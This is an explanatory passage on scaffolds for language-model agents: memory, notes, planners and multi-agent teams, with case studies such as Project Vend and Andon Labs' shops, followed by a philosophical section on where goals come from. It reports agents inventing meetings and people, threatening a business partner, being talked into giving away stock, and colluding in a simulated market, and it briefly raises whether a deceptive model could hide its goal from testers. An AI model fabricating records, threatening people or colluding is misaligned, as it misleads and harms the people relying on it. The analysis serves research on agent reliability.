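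One commenter defended that inference, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, so failures that vary are some evidence against such a goal. The post's author answered that a deceptive system might look friendly and erratic for as long as anyone was testing it. Another problem with the defense is that the measure compares separate attempts, so a model that picked a new harmful goal on each attempt, and pursued only that goal until the attempt ended, would look highly incoherent. The finding about reasoning length therefore helps an engineer decide which answers to double-check, but it is weak evidence about whether a model would stick to a goal during a long task.

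### Comparing a model with and without its scaffold

All these scores describe a model together with its scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, and they warn that another could give different results. To measure what a scaffold contributes, an engineer can remove one part at a time, such as the task list, run the same tasks with and without it, and divide the variance as we did for Lena and Omar. The engineer can't remove the whole scaffold because an agent needs some loop and tools to act at all.

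When an experiment changes two things at once, researchers can credit the result to the wrong one. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer become more reliable if they follow the same written plan on every attempt. They also turned off the randomness in how the models choose words. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed on all three attempts.

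| Agent | Usual settings | Randomness off | Randomness off, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Nearly all of OpenCUA's improvement came from turning off the randomness, but without the middle column, an engineer might credit the plan. Clearer instructions helped more, raising the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on all three attempts from 45 to 58 percent. But the researchers wrote the clearer instructions using the program that graded the results, so an ordinary user might not know what to clarify.

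The engineer should also compare the results task by task, because a scaffold can help with some tasks and hurt with others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts the tasks an agent completes every time only with the change (gained) and only without it (lost):

χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose using a task list gains 18 tasks and loses 6. The result is 144 / 24 = 6, so the list probably helps. If it gained 50 and lost 38, the net gain would still be 12, but the result would be 144 / 88, or about 1.6, which could easily be chance.

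Finally, the engineer should check the size of the errors as well as their consistency. If a rule made model B pay the same wrong refund of $103 every time, its incoherence would fall from 90 percent to zero, but its error would fall only from 10 to 9.

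## Giving language-model agents memory, task lists and planners

An agent processes a refund in a few steps, but engineers also give agents jobs that take thousands, such as running a shop for a year. The record of that work soon outgrows the context window, so the scaffold has to control what the model sees at each step. Engineers often add a notes file, a task list or a planner to help the agent keep to its goal.

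### Following one rule through a long task

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to run her online store for a year and earn as much as possible. On day 40, the agent opens an email from her banning kettles from a supplier called Northway because they leak. The owner is invented, but the scaffold described here is the one Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) built for a simulated store in *E-Commerce Bench*.

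On each round of its loop, the agent uses one or more tools, such as a stock check, and the scaffold adds the results to the text in the window. Each round added an average of 431 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model Kimi K2.6 and 2,759 for GPT-5.5.

The window holds 128,000 tokens. As it fills, stock reports and sales figures accumulate after the email. The ban is still in the window, but the model may overlook it, because models start to use long texts less reliably long before the window is full.

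When the text reaches 120,000 tokens, the scaffold deletes the oldest rounds until it has removed about 60,000. It always keeps the opening instructions and the two latest rounds. The agent will therefore still see the instruction to earn money, but the ban from day 40 will eventually be deleted. Across 90 runs with 18 models, the scaffold deleted text 1,495 times, or about 17 times per run.

Other scaffolds have a model summarize the old text and keep only the summary. If the model summarizes a ban on a named supplier as "quality problems with some kettles", the supplier's name is lost and the ban becomes a vague warning.

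The agent can preserve the ban by writing it in a notes file, which the scaffold stores outside the window. Fan and colleagues allowed 20 notes and told the agents in advance how the deletion worked. But the agent has to identify the ban on day 40 as something it will need later, and on day 200 it has to open its notes before it orders kettles. Some scaffolds show the notes to the model at every step, so the agent doesn't have to open them, but this takes up space in the window. If Northway fixes its kettles and the owner lifts the ban, the agent also has to correct the note.

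A task list records which steps the agent has done and which remain. It could still contain "reorder kettles every month" from day 10, without mentioning the supplier. A planner, often a separate call to a model, breaks the goal into smaller tasks before the work starts. If the planner ran only on day 1, its plan couldn't reflect the ban. It might also turn "earn as much as possible" into "sell more kettles each month", and the agent could then complete every task and still lose money.

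### A large test in which notes didn't help

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared an ordinary agent loop with a version that added a notes tool and showed the agent its notes at every step. They tested 10 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times with the notes tool and three times without it, for 23,392 completed attempts in all.

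Agents received credit for partly finished work. Each task had parts with weights that added up to 1, and the score for an attempt was the total weight of the parts the agent got right. In one programming task, finding the cause of a slow database query was worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that found and fixed the problem but damaged the data and failed the tests would score 0.60.

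Notes did not raise any model's average score on tasks that would take a person more than half an hour. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2's from 0.71 to 0.58, while MiniMax M2.5's stayed at 0.88. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as unaffected. However, three models' scores fell by the same rounded amount, 0.03, and two of those models are counted as harmed and one as unaffected. Only four models' scores fell by more than 0.03.

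Their explanation is that writing notes used up some of the limited steps in each attempt, and that the growing notes took up space. They didn't test this directly. They could have added a group of agents whose notes the scaffold discarded, since those agents would use up steps writing notes but get no benefit from reading them.

The agents also had little need for notes. Both scaffolds kept the conversation history in the context window, so the notes largely repeated text the model could already read. Document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls. The kettle ban would probably have stayed in the window throughout. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding notes to jobs that fit in the window, but weak evidence about longer jobs.

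### Reminders from a second model

A scaffold can also use a separate model to manage memory. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory agent that monitors another agent's work. At every step in the main tests, the memory agent reads the last eight messages, updates a store of facts and past attempts, and then sends the working agent either a short reminder or nothing. The working agent therefore uses none of its own steps to take notes.

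In one simulated case, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, the working agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified records.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 32 of 85 tasks alone and 39 with reminders on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing computer commands. Wu and colleagues tried several versions of the design on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench to find out which part helped. τ²-Bench is a successor to the test for which Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k.

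| Added to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.0% |
| The whole memory store, shown at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders, but no memory store | 60.8% |
| Mem0, an existing memory search tool | 60.8% |
| Memory store, with reminders only when useful | 61.2% |
| Memory store, with a reminder at every step | 61.5% |

Every version helped, but the last four differ by no more than two tasks out of 278, and the agent tried each task only once. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that gives airline, retail and telecom tasks equal weight, and on that measure their full design leads by 0.8 points. The reminders without a memory store did nearly as well as the full design on the measure in the table, but brought only about half its gain on the equal-weight average.

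Some of the benefit probably came from advice rather than memory, because the memory agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the one it was helping. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, served as the memory agent without special training, the other agent did slightly worse than it had alone. An engineer who copies this design with a cheap memory agent may therefore get no benefit.

### Writing a rule and then breaking it

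Notes should matter more when the scaffold deletes old text quickly. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000. Each agent could see only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad, a notes file that the scaffold showed it at every turn. About a third of the clients were traps whose jobs, once accepted, grew so much that the agent would almost certainly miss the deadline. An agent that didn't write down which clients did this could accept work from them again.

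He et al. ran 12 models three times each and report that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The three models that ended with the most money wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while most of the others wrote fewer than one. But every model had a scratchpad, so we can't tell from this comparison how much having one helped. Models that are better at business may also be better at noticing what to write down.

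Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more notes per turn than GLM-5, which came second, yet it went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one, it wrote down a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most on average, but it also once accepted work from a client on its own blacklist.

He and colleagues isolated another part of the scaffold by changing how many past turns the agent could see. They tested four models with 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns. Three models did best with 30 and one with 20, and each did worse with more turns than that. Three runs per setting are too few to establish the ideal number, but giving an agent more of its history clearly doesn't always help.

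Agents can also miss chances to use what they have learned. In Fan and colleagues' simulated store, the models used only 2.1 percent of their tool calls for notes. Over the year, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining down the price of items they reordered from the same honest supplier, although a note of the best past price would have given them a target.

### Finding out where memory fails

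If the agent orders the banned kettles on day 200, the owner can't tell from the order what went wrong. The agent may never have written the ban down, may have failed to find the note, or may have read the note and ignored it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduced a test called AgingBench that separates these failures. It puts an agent through a long series of conversations and asks it about facts from them under three conditions:

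- The agent uses its own memory as usual.
- The agent keeps its own stored notes, but a perfect search finds the relevant ones.
- The agent gets the relevant passages from the original conversations.

Suppose the agent answers 50, 65 and 90 percent of questions correctly in these conditions. These invented figures give:

| Failure | Calculation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the note | 65 − 50 | 15 |
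| Writing the note | 90 − 65 | 25 |
| Using the information | 100 − 90 | 10 |

Even a perfect search tool would recover only 15 of the 50 lost points, so the engineer should first change how the agent writes its notes.

Zhu and colleagues compared ten memory systems over 50 conversations. These are the results for three of them, each tested with an older model, GPT-4o mini, and a newer one, GPT-6 Luna. A fact counts as lost if it is missing from memory after the last conversation. An answer counts as outdated if the agent gives an old version of a fact that has changed.

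| Memory system | Facts lost, GPT-4o mini | Facts lost, GPT-6 Luna | Outdated answers, GPT-4o mini | Outdated answers, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the full history | 0% | 0% | 57% | 54% |
| Notes that the model edits | 76% | 9% | 50% | 6% |
| A summary that the model rewrites | 88% | 56% | 56% | 13% |

The newer model is much better at keeping its own notes, but using it makes little difference to searches of the full history, because the search program chooses which passages the model sees and often returns the old version of a fact. Notes edited by a strong model therefore seem better for rules that may change, such as the kettle ban. A searchable history is safer for details whose importance nobody can predict.

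Testing agents with direct questions also makes their memory look better than it is. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked for something that depended on a stored fact, such as an email to "my gym", accuracy fell. The agents usually produced a draft that looked complete but had a wrong or missing detail, and they rarely asked the user about it. An engineer should therefore test the kettle ban by asking the agent to restock the shop, because asking which suppliers are banned would remind it to check its memory.

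### Goal drift over a simulated year

Agents can fail at long jobs even when their context window has room for everything they need. Vending-Bench, created by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. In the first tests, every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. The timing of these failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a larger window probably wouldn't have prevented them.

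According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor simulates a full year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version with competing machines, in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with scores from the version without competitors, because rivals can undercut a machine's prices.

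*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with three people at running an online shop for a simulated year. The people had never run an online shop before. Each model did the task three times in each of two scaffolds. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in a scaffold called Hermes, ended with 27.3 percent of the people's average net assets.

Many agents showed goal drift, a gradual departure from their assigned goal. Qwen3.7-Max, in the simpler scaffold, acted in 68 percent of its twice-daily turns early in the year but in only 23 percent by the end. It spent more of its remaining work checking for supplier problems and did little to find new products. Low activity alone doesn't prove drift, since a well-run shop might need less attention, but the people stayed active all year and earned far more. In another run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't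 recover, then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 turns.

Memory made some mistakes last longer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, although demand for each product did not depend on the others. It cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered the end of the simulation as day 285 and stopped adding products with 83 days left. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 passed and the simulation continued.

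Both agents acted consistently with their notes, so an auditor who checked only for that consistency would have found nothing wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 also dated its ideas and marked them as validated or rejected, but this labeling didn't solve the problem either. The model could have tested its theory by putting a few products back and seeing whether sales of the others fell.

### What task lists and plans add

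Comparing Shi and colleagues' two scaffolds also shows how much the same model can gain from a better scaffold. The simpler one, ReAct, gave the model the shop's tools and a notes file. Hermes added a task list, planning tools, a way to run programs, and skills, which are reusable instructions the agent writes for itself. The table gives average final net assets for four of the eight models, in thousands of Chinese yuan.

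| Model | ReAct | Hermes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 | +12% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 | +188% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | −4% |

Across all eight models, average net assets were 53 percent higher in Hermes. Without Qwen3.7-Max, whose three Hermes runs varied widely, the figure would be 36 percent.

The comparison can't show whether the task list helped, because Hermes added so much else. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used its first turn to write a program that priced 50 products at once. To isolate the task list's effect, researchers would have to remove it from Hermes and leave everything else in place.

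Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a plan when they tested three computer-use agents. With randomness already turned off, a fixed written plan helped one agent, barely affected another and hurt the third, even though the tasks were much shorter than a year of running a shop.

### Gains from the scaffold and gains from newer models

Measuring how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold is an open problem, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. Researchers can make some progress by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

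Fan and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed and changed only the model. Each model started with ¥100,000. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with an average of ¥258,000, Opus 4.7 with ¥259,000 and Opus 4.8 with ¥498,000. Opus 4.6 also went bankrupt in two of its five runs, while the two later models never did. Results varied a lot between runs, but a better notes file can't explain these gains, because all three models had the same one.

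Wu and colleagues' results allow both comparisons at once:

| Test | Model | Alone | With the memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Customer service | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Customer service | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

On the customer-service tasks, the newer model alone added 11.2 points and the memory agent alone added 6.8. Together they added 13.7 points, less than the 18 expected if the two gains were independent. On Terminal-Bench they added 8.3 points together, less than the expected 14.2 and no more than the memory agent alone. The newer model apparently already avoids some of the mistakes that the reminders prevent. The comparison overstates what the scaffold contributes to Sonnet 4.5, since the memory agent sending the reminders is itself Opus 4.6.

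But a better model doesn't always make the scaffold less useful. Qwen3.7-Max earned more than Kimi K2.6 in Hermes and less in ReAct, so a company that compared them in only one scaffold could pick the wrong model for the other. Zhu and colleagues also found that replacing the model that maintains a memory can make the memory lose facts it had kept, even when the new model is stronger overall. An engineer who upgrades the model should repeat the tests with and without each part of the scaffold, and check that the notes still contain the kettle ban.

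## Giving language-model agents procedures, roles and managers

Instead of relying on her agent's notes to enforce the kettle ban, the shop owner could require it to check the supplier before every order, or have a second agent approve its purchases. Human firms do both, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried similar measures on an agent running a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first and later had few weeks at a loss.

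### A shopkeeper working alone

The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it alone under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

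Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

Those were mistakes of judgment, but Claudius was also inconsistent about discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off until one of them pointed out that they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

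On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service, and it later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then Claudius noticed that the date was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, in which security explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Afterward, Claudius went back to normal.

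Anthropic doesn't know what caused this or how Claudius recovered. The invented meeting shows a risk of using notes files, since an agent that reads its notes later can't easily tell a false entry from a true one.

### What each addition did

Anthropic thought Claudius needed more scaffolding, and that its training to be helpful made it too willing to agree with customers. In the second phase, it made these additions among others:

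| Addition | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Keep track of customers, suppliers and orders | None reported separately |
| Purchase costs always visible | Avoid selling at a loss | None reported separately |
| Required checks of price and delivery time | Prevent hasty quotes | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| A "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash | Set targets and approve financial decisions | Fewer discounts, more refunds and credits |
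| A merchandise agent, Clothius | Design and order shirts, hats and other goods | Many profitable products |

The required checks were among the most effective changes. Claudius used to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both first. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures help workers avoid mistakes that others have already made. The check also has the features of a good if–then plan, since a customer's request is an obvious cue and the agent can look up a price immediately.

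The CEO was less successful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

The shop can therefore give away more money even as it gives fewer discounts. In an invented example, it gives 50 discounts of $2 and five refunds of $10 a month, at a total cost of $150. If discounts fell by 80 percent and refunds tripled, discounts would cost $20 and refunds $150, for a total of $170. Anthropic itself suspects that the shop may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

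Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Suppose a worker agrees to 20 percent of unreasonable requests, and its manager would also approve 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 20 percent still get through, and the manager adds cost without stopping any of them.

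In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Seymour Cash's different title and instructions didn't make it any more likely to notice the problem.

Clothius, another AI agent, did a separate job rather than review Claudius's work. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because this left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Andon Labs also helped by buying a machine to engrave tungsten cubes, which made it much easier for Clothius to profit from them.

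### Why this is a case study

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from any one addition, because Anthropic changed so much at once. It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, added tools and opened machines in New York and London. Customers also grew tired of pressing for deals. A newer model alone might account for much of the gain, as it did in Fan and colleagues' simulated store.

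Anthropic could have separated these causes by replaying saved customer requests to one model and removing one addition at a time, although a replay would not show how customers respond to a refusal.

The shop also did better with honest customers than with dishonest ones. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the setup in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

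### When a team beats one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the controlled comparison that Project Vend lacks. They tested nine models, each working alone and in four kinds of team, and kept the tools, instructions and total computation the same. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second they debated, in the third they reported to a coordinator that checked their work, and in the fourth they debated and reported to a coordinator.

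The table gives average results for five of the six kinds of task. Changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +81 percent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

| Task | One agent succeeds | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
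| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average. They did better than single agents when the agents could work on different parts of a task at the same time. In financial analysis, for example, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings.

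Making a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps, and each depends on the one before. In a team of three agents, one had the job of finding the recipe, which takes a single search, and another had the job of checking supplies that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. The messages between them used computation that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Teams also tended to stop helping on tasks where a single agent could succeed more than about 45 percent of the time. If that holds for newer models, dividing the work will help with fewer tasks as models improve. But Kim and colleagues gave each team only as much computation in total as a single agent, so a company willing to pay for more might get better results from a team than they did.

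A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a team with a coordinator took about 28. Kim and colleagues project about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have also blamed the limits of larger teams on agents repeating one another's work.

### When errors spread

A coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked separately, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work caused by failures between agents, and the difference in failure rates was much smaller. Single agents failed at 53.4 percent of tasks, separate agents at 63.0 percent and coordinated teams at 53.7 percent, so the coordinator mostly undid the harm of splitting up the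 work.

Using different models for the manager and the workers might reduce shared blind spots. In a small test on web research, coordinated teams of mixed models scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model. But the mixed teams included weaker models, so the test doesn't show whether an equally capable manager from another company would have noticed the onion law.

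Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined over 1,600 records of agent teams and sorted their failures into 14 types. They traced 44.2 percent of failures to the design of the system, for example when agents disobeyed the task description. Another 32.3 percent arose between agents, such as when one ignored what another had told it or didn't ask about an unclear request. The remaining 23.5 percent were failures to check the work.

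So about a third of the failures were coordination problems in the narrow sense. The other two-thirds aren't all the result of using a team, because a single agent can also disobey its instructions or forget to check its work. Cemri and colleagues also tried two fixes. Giving the agent in the CEO role the final say raised success by 9.4 percent, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 percent. The models were older, but the results fit Anthropic's experience that a required check helps more than a manager.

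Checks can fail too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that made forecasts together. In one case, they criticized one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A firm that adds a review stage should therefore test whether reviewers ever change wrong answers and how often they change right ones.

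*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when agents work for different people, the same act can be loyal to one person and a failure for another. For example, a buyer's agent that keeps its client's budget secret is doing its job, even if the seller's agent can't complete the sale without knowing it.

### Andon Labs' later shops

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as CEO and other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, while people do the physical work.

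In San Francisco, an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000 and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

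An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee told the Associated Press that Mona forgets past orders once they leave its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

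Newer models still don't reliably make money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest public models each started five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, and the agents could create other agents to help them (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
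| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

An agent that did nothing would have ranked first. Few new businesses make a profit in three days, so these losses are weaker evidence of inconsistency than the attendance policy and the napkins.

### What human firms have that these shops lack

Procedures work in human firms partly because people remember them. If a manager forgot the attendance policy, the workers who arrived on time would probably remind her. Luna had written the rule down, but nothing prompted it to check. As in the Indian textile plants, a procedure probably lasts longer when it is part of the work. Claudius's instructions, for example, called for a price check whenever a customer asked for a new product.

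Firms also get different judgments from different people. Simon and Dearborn found that sales and manufacturing executives saw different problems in the same company. These differences can cause conflict, but one department may catch what another misses. Giving two copies of a model different job titles offers much less of this protection.

Employees also usually know whose orders count. Dana might refuse to buy a pump from her manager's cousin, and she wouldn't let a supplier choose her manager. A rule offers little protection if a customer can talk the agent out of it. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one Anthropic employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a particular name. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new CEO, and the people running the project had to take back control.

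People also learn from their mistakes and have something to lose. A clerk who sells tungsten below cost may remember the embarrassment for years. Claudius could retain a lesson only in its notes, instructions or context window.

An engineer can make up for some of these gaps by putting the rule in ordinary software. A checkout program can reject every price below cost, no matter what a customer says. But the program needs accurate costs, and it also has to limit refunds and credits, or the agent can give the money back after the sale.

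## Checking where the goals come from

A checkout program that rejects every price below cost can make a shop agent trade as though it wanted a profit, even if the agent would otherwise give the stock away. An engineer who sees an agent steadily pursuing a goal therefore still has to find out where the goal comes from. A scaffold could be doing any of three things:

- Channeling: it directs a drive the agent already has. Lena wants healthy teeth, and a reminder on her phone gets her to the dentist.
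- Supply: it gives the agent a goal it lacked. Dana had no interest in pumps until a factory hired her to buy them.
- Change: it alters what the agent wants. After ten years of comparing quotes, Dana might dislike careless purchases so much that she checks her neighbors' bills for fun.

The difference matters when circumstances change. Without the reminder, Lena might miss her appointment, but she would still want healthy teeth. Dana would stop caring about pumps if she changed jobs, unless the work had changed her own interests.

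### Means and ends

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for channeling in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He called reason the "slave of the passions" because it can show people how to get what they want but can't make them want it. Someone who craves a fruit because she expects it to taste good will stop craving it when she learns it is sour.

If Hume is right, a calendar or a ledger can't give a goal to someone who wants nothing. Sombart and Nussbaum thought ledgers had given merchants a new goal. On Hume's view, a profit figure could only have shown them a new way to get something they already wanted, such as comfort or status.

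We can test whether people want something only as a means by making it useless and seeing whether they lose interest. Currency collapses have tested this for money several times. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) uses the name Tool Theory for the view that people want money only for what it buys. As the theory predicts, people quickly lose interest in the failed currency. When the rouble collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, much of the Russian economy went back to barter, while Central Europeans turned to dollars and German marks.

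### Goals that come with the job

Economists who run laboratory markets need participants with known preferences, so they use payments to create them. Vernon Smith called this method induced value and described it in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). Each buyer gets a private sheet that lists what the experimenter will pay for otherwise worthless tokens. Suppose Mei's sheet lists $9 for her first token, $6 for her second and $4 for her third, and tokens cost $5 each in the market. She earns the most by buying two.

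| Tokens Mei buys | Experimenter pays | Mei spends | Mei keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| 3 | $19 | $15 | $4 |

Mei will buy two. More generally, if R(q) is the total payment for q tokens, p is their price and U is the value she puts on money, she maximizes:

U[R(q) − pq]

As long as she prefers more money to less, she should keep buying tokens until the payment for one more no longer exceeds its price. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much she likes money, because U doesn't affect how many tokens she should buy.

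The method gives Mei the goal of buying two tokens, but this works only because she wants money. A scaffold can therefore set an agent's target even when the motive is the agent's own. The experimenter can check where the target comes from by giving Mei a different sheet. If her purchases follow the new sheet, she had no attachment to buying two tokens. Gode and Sunder similarly assigned values to their random traders, so a market can look purposeful even when its traders want nothing.

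Smith warns that payment doesn't give an experimenter complete control. Participants may find trading tedious, so experimenters often add a small commission, such as five cents a trade. They may also care what others earn, so experimenters keep each person's payments private. Some people will try hard to earn imaginary profits, but Smith expects those results to depend more on who runs the experiment and who takes part.

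Simon's account of employees is similar. Dana's wage explains why she comes to work, while the decision premises the factory gives her explain why she looks for pumps with low running costs. If she moved to a rival, she would probably start saving the rival money right away. If she still worried about the old factory's electricity bill, that would mean the job had changed what she wants.

### When a means becomes an end

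The psychologist Gordon Allport thought this kind of change was normal. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then become independent of them. A man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he has become a rich banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when nobody would notice and the extra care costs him money.

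Stories like these may have other explanations. The banker may miss the company or the excitement, which he wanted all along. Allport also cites experiments in which rats kept performing a habit they had learned when hungry, even after they had eaten their fill. The behavior persisted, but that doesn't show that the rats wanted to perform it. If they wanted to run a particular path, they would look for a way around when somebody blocked it.

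Allport's rival William McDougall asked why skills people have mastered don't become motives. People are very good at walking and getting dressed, yet they seldom do either for its own sake. Allport conceded the point and limited his theory to skills people are still improving and interests they can never complete. Under the narrower theory, a clerk who has mastered a checklist may keep using it but won't miss it if it is removed. Dana is more likely to become attached to finding bargains, because there could always be a better one.

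Lea and Webley think something similar happens with money. Their Drug Theory holds that money also attracts people directly, by triggering responses that evolved for other purposes, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing energy. They offer several kinds of evidence:

- People respond to amounts of money as well as to what the money buys. For example, a worker might prefer a 5 percent raise with 6 percent inflation to no raise with stable prices, although the raise leaves her slightly poorer.
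- People remembered old British coins as larger than identical coins with new decimal names, which inflation had made less valuable.
- Young British adults thought money an unsuitable present for their mothers, although a mother could spend it on whatever she liked. A book token, which can buy only books, was often much more acceptable.

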